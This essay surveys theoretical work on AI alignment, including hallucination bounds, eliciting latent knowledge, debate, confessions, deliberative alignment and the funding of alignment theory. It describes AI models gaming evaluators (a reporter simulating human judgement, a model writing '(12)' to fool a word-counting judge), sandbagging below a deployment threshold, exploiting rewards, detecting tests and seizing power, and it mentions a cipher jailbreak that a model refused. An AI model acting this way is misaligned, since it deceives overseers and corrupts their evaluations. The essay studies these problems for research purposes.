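The classifier can go wrong by accepting false statements or by rejecting true ones. Each false statement it accepts has a probability above 1/E, so accepting many of them means the model often writes falsehoods. If it rejects true statements that make up a large share of the training data, a calibrated model must put about that share of its own probability below the threshold. True statements can take up at most V/E of this, because each has a probability of 1/E or less, so the rest must go to false statements.

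Birthdays illustrate the theorem. No pattern links a person's name to a birthday, so a model can only memorise the dates it has seen. Kalai and colleagues use an estimator due to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, the correction terms in the theorem lower this by only about one percentage point. They also describe an efficient algorithm whose error rate nearly matches this lower bound. The theorem strengthens Kalai and Santosh Vempala's earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) by allowing for prompts and for the answer "I don't know".

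The theorem doesn't imply that hallucination is inevitable. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it has a large calibration gap. The first stage of training pushes this gap towards zero, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Later stages could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers simply as right or wrong, and only one gave any credit for "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong marking, a model that is 10% sure of an answer scores better on average by guessing.

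They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. This corrects a misspecified reward, the kind of failure that Aaronson's description leaves out.

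The theory is less useful for unfamiliar inputs because the theorem assumes that the model's prompts come from the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues treat unusual prompts as a separate cause of error, and give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. They expect even higher error rates when prompts differ from the training data, but the theorem doesn't predict how much higher.

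### What newer theorems assume

No guarantee is possible without an assumption linking the new inputs to the old ones. Several theorems from 2026 make this link in different ways.

The most direct way to predict behaviour on new kinds of input is to collect a sample of them. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a bound for a model facing a different distribution of prompts. It assumes access to prompts from the new distribution and to a verifier that can score any answer to them. The bound doesn't depend on the model's size, because the model is already fixed when the new sample is drawn. This is in effect a well-analysed test on the new distribution, and it's available only for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as some mathematics and programming.

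Another option is to assume that the old distributions and the new one are all random draws from a single "meta-distribution", as *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) does. That assumption might suit a model trained on data from 50 hospitals and then used in a 51st. It suits the release of a more capable AI system less well, because nobody has a sample of earlier releases like it.

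A third group of results concerns new combinations of familiar parts. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) bounds a model's error on a new task by a multiple of its total error on the task's components, so the training data has to cover those components. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) tests predictions of this kind on small artificial worlds, in which networks had to combine facts in ways the training data left ambiguous. Adding one fact that removed the ambiguity raised accuracy on unseen combinations from 3–11% to 77–100%, depending on the depth. The theory also predicted how long this would take, with a median error of no more than 10 passes through the data, though only for worlds whose rules the researchers had written themselves.

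Aaronson and colleagues assume instead that only irrelevant features change. Aaronson began this work at OpenAI and continued it in Texas. In their theorem, each input has n features, and the only rules considered are sparse ones, which depend on at most k of those features. If the right rule is sparse and the learner finds a sparse rule that fits enough examples, the learned rule will also work on any new distribution that matches the old one on the features either rule uses, however much everything else changes. Because the learner doesn't know in advance which features matter, it needs extra examples in proportion to k log n, so going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the number of extra examples.

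This handles the red pixel example. The rule "cat" ignores the pixel, so changing the pixel's colour can't affect it, and a preference for sparse rules favours it over the rule that also uses the pixel. The first layer of a neural network usually mixes its inputs, so a second version of the theorem covers rules that depend on a few combinations of features.

They illustrated the idea with census data, training a simple model to predict which Californians earned more than $50,000 and testing it on Texans. Using 8 of the 711 available columns, the model was 81.7% accurate in Texas. Accuracy there peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 700, while accuracy on new Californians stayed near 87.6%. The result is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because they compared the two states one column at a time and the theorem requires the relevant columns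 to match jointly.

The theorem is hard to apply to alignment because its condition concerns the features the learned rule uses. "Behave well" is sparser than "behave well when this looks like a test", which is a reason to hope that training favours the first rule. But if a model has learned the second, its behaviour depends on a feature that changes on release, and the theorem no longer applies. To know whether it applies, a developer would have to find out which features the network uses, which is again the problem of interpretability. The right rule may not be sparse either, since good behaviour can depend on almost any detail of a situation.

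Another response is to do without distributions altogether. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) argues that nobody can check, even in principle, whether data are independent samples from a fixed distribution. It criticises the use of "out-of-distribution" to explain both good and bad performance, and develops a theory of generalisation that does not assume random sampling. UK AISI similarly says that most explanations of language models' failures on unfamiliar inputs are stories told afterwards, and that a quantitative theory should predict such failures in advance.

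### A theory of agents

Vanessa Kosoy wants a more general theory, covering agents that learn about the world while acting in it. Her learning-theoretic agenda dates from 2018, and she revised it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* in 2023. She argues that experiments alone can't give much confidence about new domains, larger scales or different architectures. A proof wouldn't give certainty, but it would reduce the problem to checking the proof's assumptions. She compares this to a provably secure protocol, which doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

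Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable world, gives more weight to those with short descriptions, and acts to maximise its expected reward. No computer can run it, and it does well only on average over possible worlds. Kosoy wants guarantees for whichever world the agent is actually in. Such a guarantee is usually a bound on regret, which is how much less reward the agent earned than the best strategy would have. She takes humans as a hint that such guarantees are possible, since evolution selected people for gathering berries and escaping lions, yet they can write code.

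Three obstacles stand in the way:

- **Traps:** In one world, action A leads permanently to a bad state and action B to a good one. In another world it is the other way round. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't learn without risking a permanent mistake, so no regret bound covers both.
- **Passwords:** An environment can be simple to describe and still take very long to learn. If the only reward lies behind a random 40-bit password, an agent needs about 550 billion guesses on average.
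- **A world outside the model:** Bayesian guarantees usually assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. The real world contains the agent itself and others like it, so no agent can hold a complete description of it.

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism largely to deal with the last of these. In this framework, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the action whose worst case within the set is best. Suppose one machine pays out half the time, and another pays out between 20% and 90% of the time. A Bayesian who considers every rate in that range equally likely expects 55% from the second machine and chooses it. An infra-Bayesian agent with no basis for assigning probabilities to the rates compares the second machine's worst case, 20%, with the first machine's 50% and chooses the first machine. Because a hypothesis can be a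 set of distributions, it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, and any guarantee holds however the open part turns out.

Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends one of the most general theories of regret to hypotheses of this kind. In *New paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, Kosoy says the resulting bounds are not quite as tight as the originals. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent, for simple repeated choices, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). Its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard learning agents. It also chose well in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. But the experiments contained no traps, because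 the agent's choices had no lasting effect on its surroundings.

Kosoy's alignment proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, is still informal. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would work out which processes in it are agents, identify its user among them and infer what the user wants. It would then act to satisfy those wants. Her criterion for success is that the AI maximises the user's goals as judged by the user's own beliefs. This at least addresses the missing specification, but every step needs mathematics that nobody has developed.

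Progress also depends on very few people. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's request for money to hire a third researcher, described a group of two that had spent about $400,000 in the past year. The request raised nothing. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution, but finds it much harder to say whether the solution will come in time.

### Asymptotic guarantees

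Resolution hopes to get useful theorems sooner by proving a weaker kind of result, an asymptotic guarantee. Such a guarantee means that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. According to Resolution, these guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for neural networks or any other learner powerful enough to plausibly reach human-level AI.

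Resolution intends to assume, rather than prove, that neural network training works in certain ways, prove that a method such as debate is then safe, and use experiments to bring real training as close to the assumptions as possible. Its founders admit that their theories will be toy versions and that the assumptions may not strictly hold. The approach makes explicit what has to be true of training, so experimenters know what to check. Its weakness is that an asymptotic guarantee holds only at a "large enough" scale and may not give a number for that scale, whereas even the simplest PAC bound gives a number, though it may be as large as 8 trillion.

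Such a guarantee also needs a way to handle new inputs. One option is to keep training the model on the inputs it receives in use, so that the training data stays close to the current inputs. UK AISI notes that this limits only the average regret. If the theorem allows √T mistakes in T decisions, the error rate falls towards zero as T grows, but a system that makes a million decisions may still make 1,000 mistakes. That may be acceptable for a system that drafts emails, but in a world with traps it may be impossible to recover from even one mistake.

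UK AISI therefore asks whether a similar method could work on actions the model is considering but hasn't yet taken. It also asks whether a model contains enough information for researchers to construct the situations in which it would misbehave. If so, developers could train the model on those situations before release, when mistakes are still harmless.

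## Which working habits of theorists transferred well or poorly?

Few theorems about alignment apply to the models that companies train, but theorists also brought working habits that can be useful without a theorem. In 2021 Christiano considered learning theory the most relevant part of theoretical computer science. He thought designing and analysing algorithms in any field was also useful practice, especially if it involved turning vague ideas into definitions, though people would gain less for their effort. He singled out cryptography, algorithmic game theory and the study of online algorithms, which must make decisions before seeing all their input.

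Theorists tend to define a problem before solving it, assume an adversary, reduce one problem to another and prefer proof to experiment. ARC's early work tested most of these habits on a single problem. But Christiano and Barak both ran experiments at OpenAI that involved very little theory.

### Defining the problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, and a predictor works out what the camera would show under each plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so people would still see a safe diamond. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense "know" about the trick. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training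 a model to report what it knows in such cases.

Christiano and colleagues started work without waiting for a formal definition of knowledge. They limited themselves to failures that nobody would dispute, in which the model understands a simple question and gives a clearly wrong answer, yet correctly predicts the consequences of the event it denies. They thought the field would have made significant progress by the time anyone had to argue about whether a model "really knew" something.

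Four and a half years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) gave a formal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world as a diagram of variables linked by cause and effect, and the AI's beliefs as a second version of that diagram. An answer is truthful if it matches the variable's real value, and honest if it is the value the AI considers most probable. An AI that thinks there was a 70% chance of sunshine yesterday is honest if it answers "sunny", even if the day was overcast.

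These definitions let them prove an impossibility theorem. Suppose an evaluator rewards every answer that matches its own best guess. One AI answers honestly, and another predicts what the evaluator will accept. If both are capable enough and the evaluator is right about every training question, the two AIs give the same answers in training and earn the same reward. A training method based only on performance can't distinguish between them, so it can't guarantee an honest AI if the evaluator would be wrong in any situation outside training.

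If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally will predict the evaluator's judgments instead of answering honestly.

The precise statement makes it easier to see what a solution would need. The theorem doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal activity, or training that favours honesty for some other reason, such as simplicity. It also rules out only a guarantee that training will work, and doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong.

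But the definition leaves out a part of the problem that Christiano and colleagues had identified as crucial. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they can't represent an AI whose concepts differ from human ones. Their main conclusion is also close to one that ARC had reached informally in 2021, so the definition sharpened an insight that researchers already had. The habit helped more clearly in ARC's later estimation work, where a precise target let outsiders compete to do better, even though ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

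Irving takes a middle position. He told 80,000 Hours that better definitions of alignment's core concepts may be easy to find because so few people have tried. But he doesn't expect anyone to specify a superintelligent system's goals exactly before it is too late. He hopes that training can correct its own small errors, so that an approximate target is good enough.

### Assuming an adversary

Cryptographers judge a system by whether any attacker can break it. ARC turned this habit into a two-player game. The builder proposes a training strategy for ELK, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that strategy could produce a dishonest model. The builder can reply that the story is inconsistent or that training would still produce an honest model, but not that the story is unlikely. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* points out that any counterexample counts, however improbable.

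In the opening round, the builder adds a "reporter" to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions, and people train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. The breaker then describes two reporters that do equally well in training:

- **The direct translator** converts what the predictor knows into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, this reporter can look through those points to see whether the diamond is in the vault.
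- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. It answers correctly until the vault's AI finds a trick that would fool people, and then says the diamond is safe.

The builder's later proposals try to give the direct translator an advantage.

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's reply |
|---|---|
| Ask a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people and label the results | A reporter could reason better than any observer but still use only human concepts |
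| Use AI assistants to teach people new science, so that they can label harder cases | Training may learn some facts far more cheaply than science can explain them |
| Search for changes to people's own model of the world that most improve their predictions | The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond |
| Penalise answers that look inconsistent across different situations | A reporter could learn to look consistent to whoever is checking |

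For example, the camera's software might have 100 flaws that a person could think of. The human operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer happens to think only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A simple human simulator would copy the observer's mistake and lose reward. A better one would check all 100 flaws and label every training case correctly, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

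The game led Christiano and colleagues to conclude that debate and similar methods would not solve ELK in the worst case, even if they worked perfectly as ways to improve people's understanding. Better labels aren't enough, because a bad reporter can always imitate the best labels people can give. Something in the training process also has to favour the direct translator. They considered several possibilities, such as rewarding reporters that need less computation, and thought some helped, but the breaker defeated them all.

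In 2021 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants had to handle only the counterexamples already described, so that the breaker would need a new one. In one update, ARC reported that it had evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 for proposals from eight of them. No complete solution followed, and ARC has since moved on to estimating a network's behaviour from its weights.

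ARC insisted on the worst case because it thought a method might work for human-level AI and fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. The game is also fast, since two people can examine many strategies on paper in the time it takes to test one on a real model. The drawback is that a far-fetched counterexample can eliminate a strategy that would have worked on every system anyone builds.

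Complexity theorists know that an algorithm's worst case can be unrepresentative. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for allocating limited resources, takes exponential time on some constructed inputs but is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng later explained why by showing that small random changes to any input make the algorithm fast on average. Nobody has done a similar analysis for ELK, so it is unclear whether human simulators are a likely or a rare result of training.

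*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites somewhat encouraging experimental evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can find signs of this knowledge in the models' internal activity. It proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, with the level stated each time, and then asking it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. ARC's breaker would reply that the model was never trained under an ideal evaluator, so it might imitate a slightly better version of the evaluators it was trained under.

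### Reducing one problem to another

Reductions carried over most directly in debate, where two debaters can reduce a dispute about a million steps to a dispute about one. Christiano and colleagues used the idea more loosely, to argue that a solution to ELK would remove much of the difficulty of alignment. In their example, the cheapest way to train a very intelligent AI is to reward it for baking delicious cakes. It eventually seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes top marks. They sketch a safer way to obtain the same abilities:

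1. Search for instructions that would let people with AI assistants bake equally good cakes.
2. The best instructions may be unreadable, such as a huge physics simulation. Use a solution to ELK to find out what they imply about things people care about, such as whether anyone is alive.
3. Ask people, with AI help, to score possible futures by whether humans stay safe and keep their options open.
4. Train a new AI to achieve futures with high scores.

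They thought much of the difficulty lay in the second step, which let them concentrate on a narrow problem and put off questions about the nature of human values or agency. But in complexity theory a reduction comes with a proof that solving one problem solves the other, and this one is only a sketch. They acknowledged that every step had many potential problems, and that the final AI might still behave well in training and turn on people afterwards. A perfect solution to ELK could therefore be worth much less than they hoped.

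Theorists also use reductions to show that problems are hard. If an easy version of a problem has no solution, neither does any harder version that includes it. This is why ARC asked simple questions about a diamond and assumed a predictor that reasons in a tidy, well-understood way. A real network would be messier, but a strategy that fails in the tidy case can't work in every case.

Friedl and colleagues proved their theorem in a similar way. They began with a general result about AIs that learn the wrong goal because it matches the right one throughout training. They then showed that ELK meets the conditions of that result, with the evaluator's approval as the wrong goal.

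In alignment, reductions have been more reliable for finding failures than for building solutions. One simple counterexample can refute a claim about all cases, but the cake plan works only if all four of its steps do.

### Theorists who ran experiments

Christiano had taken a much less formal approach at OpenAI. In 2017 he, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from human preferences. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network then learned to predict a reward for each moment of behaviour. If the rewards in clip A add up to a and those in clip B to b, the model assumes that

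probability of preferring A = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The probability is 50% when the totals are equal and about 73% when A's total is higher by 1. The researchers adjusted the network until these probabilities fitted people's choices as closely as possible. They then trained the robot or game player to earn high predicted rewards, while people continued to compare new clips. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

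The theory in this method is one formula, which statisticians had used since the 1950s to rank things from paired comparisons. No theorem guaranteed that the trained system would do what people wanted. Irving recalls that Christiano and his colleague Alec Radford tried the method on language in the summer of 2017, and it didn't work. It later became a standard way to train language models. ARC's story of the vault, written in 2021, describes how training on human judgements could go wrong once people can no longer tell a good result from a convincing fake.

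Barak also moved from mathematics towards experiments. In *Math after AI*, Barak (2026) recalls that thinking about mathematical questions was his favourite activity for a very long time. Two projects he has worked on at OpenAI are almost entirely experimental.

He was one of 15 authors of the paper behind OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). Earlier methods used a company's safety rules to label examples, leaving the model to infer the rules from the labels. Deliberative alignment teaches a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before it answers) the text of the rules themselves:

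1. Developers train the model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They put the relevant rules in the prompt and have the model write out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model that can read the rules selects good examples, and the developers then delete the rules from the prompts.
3. They train the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them without being shown them.
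4. They use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, again with a reward model that can read the rules.

In one example, a user asked in a simple cipher for an untraceable way to take payments, and told the model not to reveal the decoded message. The model decoded the request in its reasoning, recognised the trick, consulted the policy and refused. OpenAI found that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing harmful requests, and also refused fewer harmless ones. The training carried over well to safety situations outside the training data.

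The method contains no theorem and no mathematical definition of safety. Its specification is a document in ordinary language, which the model has to interpret. Theorists couldn't work around the lack of a formal specification this way before models could interpret text. The evidence that the model interprets the rules correctly comes from tests, so it is only as good as the range of situations they cover.

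### Confessions

Barak's work on confessions draws more on theory. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, called a confession, that a model produces after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps its original reward and can earn more by admitting it.

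Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why confessions might work. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might still fool the judge half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can easily check one specific admission. If the judge accepts honest confessions 90% of the time, honesty in the confession earns more reward than lying.

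Debate relies on the same idea. Barak and colleagues presented it as a hypothesis and tested it experimentally. They used a weak judge to grade both the model's main answers and its confessions, on tasks such as writing a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge got worse at noticing when the main answers broke instructions, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

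OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. The false negative rate averaged 4.4% across these tests. OpenAI defines a false negative as breaking an instruction and then not confessing, so the rate depends partly on how often the model misbehaves. If the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, a rate of 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the false negatives to confusion rather than deceit.

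A later analysis with improved training found that the model was generally more likely to admit bad behaviour, but it appeared to get worse at this on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In the test, the model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline, but the motive may be what a safety team most needs to know.

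The hypothesis is also less convincing when a model claims to have done nothing wrong. The judge then has no specific flaw to verify, and checking the claim is as hard as checking the original answer. If a model learns that the judge never notices a certain kind of violation, it can deny the violation and still collect the reward. This is the same problem as the human simulator, with an AI judge in place of the human. The word-counting experiment could not show how a model would behave on tasks that nobody can check, because a stronger evaluator could count the words.

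### The dispute over proof

In 2022 Sutskever argued to Aaronson that when the concern is safety, "we tried it and it worked" is no longer good enough. He said that what researchers can prove then matters a great deal, even if it lags far behind what is probably true. Aaronson agrees, but he expects theory to play a smaller role than experiment even in the areas best suited to it, such as backdoors and debate.

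One of Aaronson's readers, Mostafa Touny, objected that researchers should first justify using proofs at all, instead of looking for places where proofs might fit. He worried that theorists were shaping their work to look important next to practitioners' success, and cited an essay by Goldreich, Barak's former supervisor. Aaronson replied that theoretical computer science had laid the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was worth finding out whether it could help here too. He added that he had never been much of a software engineer. These are good reasons for him to try, but not strong evidence that proofs will work.

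Another reader asked how far a theory of alignment could get without a theory of deep learning. Aaronson called this a fair question. Cryptography's success doesn't show how far alignment theory could get, because a cryptographer can design a system to have the properties a proof requires, whereas a language model's properties come mostly from its training.

Irving says companies do hardly any theory, although they have gone from dismissing it to saying they want more. He thinks they neglect it because decades of machine learning have taught them that experiments work, and they keep seeing new successes. He doubts that this success will last once AI passes human level, because all their data will come from weaker systems.

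He had the same disagreement with Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, when both were at OpenAI in about 2018. As Irving recalls it, Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would continue to behave well as it grew. Irving expected an abrupt change somewhere above human level. He gives two examples of how training can mislead:

- **A new domain:** DeepMind trained its Sparrow model to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team later trained it to write poetry as well, it still answered questions properly but was happy to write horribly racist poems.
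- **A weak opponent:** A Go program trained only against a weak opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. A model trained against a weak judge might learn similar tricks.

Both examples come from experiments, as did the discovery of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes found by watching people debate. Theorists described that problem mathematically only afterwards. Irving also plans small experiments to reproduce obstacles he expects in much stronger systems. His examples therefore support using theory to choose experiments more than they support relying on proof alone.

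The best argument for the experimental side is that its methods already work on real models and may improve as the models do. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used on its o-series models, takes advantage of their growing ability to reason. Barak and colleagues point out that confession training needs no answer key, so developers could include it in all of a model's reinforcement learning instead of only in a few safety exercises. They think it may be crucial that alignment spending grows in proportion to capabilities spending. A proof about idealised debaters offers no comparable way to turn more computing power into safer models.

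Irving cites a recent OpenAI result in which training a model on good behaviour improved its behaviour in other areas. If AI improves gradually, developers can check at each stage whether this continues. But he says companies have tried very hard to stop models from exploiting flaws in their rewards, and deployed models still do it. He takes this as a sign that even repeated experiments on current systems haven't produced enough understanding.

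The disagreement depends largely on whether the failures of very capable systems will first appear in milder forms. If they do, experiments should reveal many of them in time. If a model behaves perfectly until it can fool its evaluators, experiments that measure only its behaviour will miss the problem. Friedl and colleagues proved that such a model is possible, but no one has shown how likely it is.

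Irving expects AI to speed up theory more than experimental research, because a computer can check a proof automatically, which gives a clear signal for training models and directing their work. But checking a proof doesn't show that its assumptions are true of a trained network, so proving theorems faster would give experimenters more assumptions to test.

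## Did the moves change what either field works on?

A tool can change a field's direction before it works, or work well without many people adopting it. To judge influence, it helps to ask whether the work would exist if the theorist hadn't moved, whether money and people followed, and whether the move changed how companies train and test their models, in the case of alignment, or which problems researchers choose, in the case of theory.

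### Would the work exist anyway?

No one can know how the past decade would have gone without Christiano or Aaronson, but some of the work seems less likely than the rest to have been done by others. The best candidate is ARC's attempt to calculate a network's behaviour from its weights. Christiano started it, and the people working on it have usually put the full plan's chance of success at 10–20%. Few others would have begun a programme with those odds, although several groups had already used simpler versions of the methods ARC applied to random networks.

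Aaronson proposed his watermark before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but someone else would probably have found it before long, because it applies a standard cryptographic tool to a problem that teachers soon noticed. His effect on other theorists may have been larger. He says that Gunn, Christ, Zamir and Barak have since worked on watermarks, and credits them with insights "well beyond what I had". That later work produced pseudorandom codes.

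Training on human preferences changed practice far more than either did, but Christiano developed it with colleagues at two companies, and the only theory it used was a formula from the 1950s. It is hard to tell how much of the work depended on him, and harder still to argue that any of it depended on his training as a theorist.

Some theorists contributed without moving. Goldwasser helped start the work on undetectable backdoors as an academic cryptographer. She is now one of the seven advisers to UK AISI's Alignment Project. UK AISI quotes her as calling provable guarantees "absolutely fundamental" because AI is such an attractive target for attackers.

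### The Alignment Project

Money and people are easier to count than changes in what a field works on. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The next month Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote on a forum for Lean users that a core theme was getting more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other areas of theory to work on safety. The first reply was "Curious. Why complexity theory?", and Irving answered with links to the research agenda.

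The agenda lists its subjects roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. It expresses the hope of finding something like the concept of entropy, which made information theory much easier to work with. It suggests that AI security may have similar intuitive concepts that nobody has formalised yet.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 of them, about 7.5% of the original applications. The fund had grown to £27 million by then, an average of £450,000 per project. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the winners were in eight countries.

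These totals include every kind of alignment research, from mathematics to cognitive science, so they don't show how many theorists joined. Descriptions of individual projects give a better idea. UK AISI chose three to illustrate the range. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) announced another.

| Project | Who leads it | What it is about | Field |
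|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Conserving Descent | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Training whose outcome follows a known distribution | Physics |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Ben Van Roy | How training can produce a system that poses catastrophic risk | Mathematical modelling |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | John Duchi | What data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Statistics |
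| Mechanism and information design | Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Rules and incentives for AI systems, and what to let them remember | Economics |
| Scientist AI | LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio | A system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them | Machine learning |
| Test awareness | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Whether models can tell that someone is testing them | Machine learning |

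Four of these six projects are mainly mathematical, and the Alignment Project also helped pay for ARC's work on random networks. But six publicised projects are not a fair sample of 60. Only Silverstein and Ganguli's project clearly belongs to one of the four fields, though Duchi's subject borders on learning theory. The fund may have attracted as many mathematical economists as complexity theorists.

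The economists' work has had the most public attention. Mechanism design is the study of rules that produce good results even when participants have private information and their own aims. A classic example is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at £100 and faces a rival bid of £80 pays £80 whether she bids £100 or £150, and if she bids £70 she misses out on a £20 gain. She therefore has no reason to misstate what the painting is worth to her, and the seller doesn't need to know that value beforehand.

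Bergemann, Morris and Andrew Koh have written a paper applying this approach to an AI agent whose abilities and objectives nobody can fully observe. Knowledge Problem's *What Transactive Energy Already Knows* reports that the paper went viral on social media by the standards of economic theory. Papers are also starting to acknowledge UK AISI funding. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) credits a UK AISI grant and thanks Duchi and Ramesh Johari, who works with Duchi on the preferences project.

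It is less clear how long the support will last. The ELLIS grant pays five researchers for two years. In February 2026 the government announced a second round for that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to make other academic grants. It gives no reason for the change.

OpenAI provided $7.5 million, about a fifth of the fund, and had no say over which projects won. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues that AI labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It wants outsiders to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working as models grow, and it lists complexity theory and cryptography among the fund's topics. OpenAI is paying other people to explore theory as insurance,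 while its own alignment work continues much as before.

This money might have existed without the theorists who moved, since governments were already becoming interested in alignment. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that the launch came a week after the White House called for similar funding. Irving's research interests probably explain why a government fund put complexity theory near the top of its agenda, which general government interest in alignment does not. He took up those interests at OpenAI alongside Christiano, although it isn't clear that Irving trained as a theorist.

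### Resolution

In June 2026, researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus founded a nonprofit called Sequent, later renamed Resolution. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described its plan in his newsletter as a portfolio of "under-resourced research bets" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). Irving and Murfet lead the scientific side. The other founders are Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from UK AISI, and Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus.

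Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley. It planned to raise $100–150 million at first, then at least ten times as much if it could show that it could run many lines of research in parallel. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that it has already passed the first goal. The grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project and nearly 100 times Aaronson's.

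By this measure, funding for theory has grown far more than seemed likely when Aaronson went on leave. But Coefficient Giving also funds Aaronson's group, so much of the increase reflects the judgement of a single grantmaker. Kosoy's request for money to hire a third researcher still raised nothing.

The case for one large organisation starts with its founders' admission that they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself. If five approaches each had a 10% chance and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 41% of the time. But if all five relied on the same false assumption about how networks learn, adding more like them would help very little.

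Resolution goes beyond this arithmetic and argues that a partial success in one area should fill a gap in another. Theorems about debate describe an equilibrium, but they are useless if training never reaches it. Learning theory might show which equilibria training can reach, so neither subject would have to solve the whole problem. ARC's research on heuristic arguments has similarly produced conjectures that complexity theorists elsewhere may be able to settle.

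This kind of exchange needs frequent contact. Groups in separate organisations that share ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years, and the founders think superintelligence could arrive within a few years. They plan to put the groups in one organisation but give each research director wide freedom over hiring and direction. They also expect companies to withhold their most advanced models from organisations with weak security, and good security is cheaper when groups share it.

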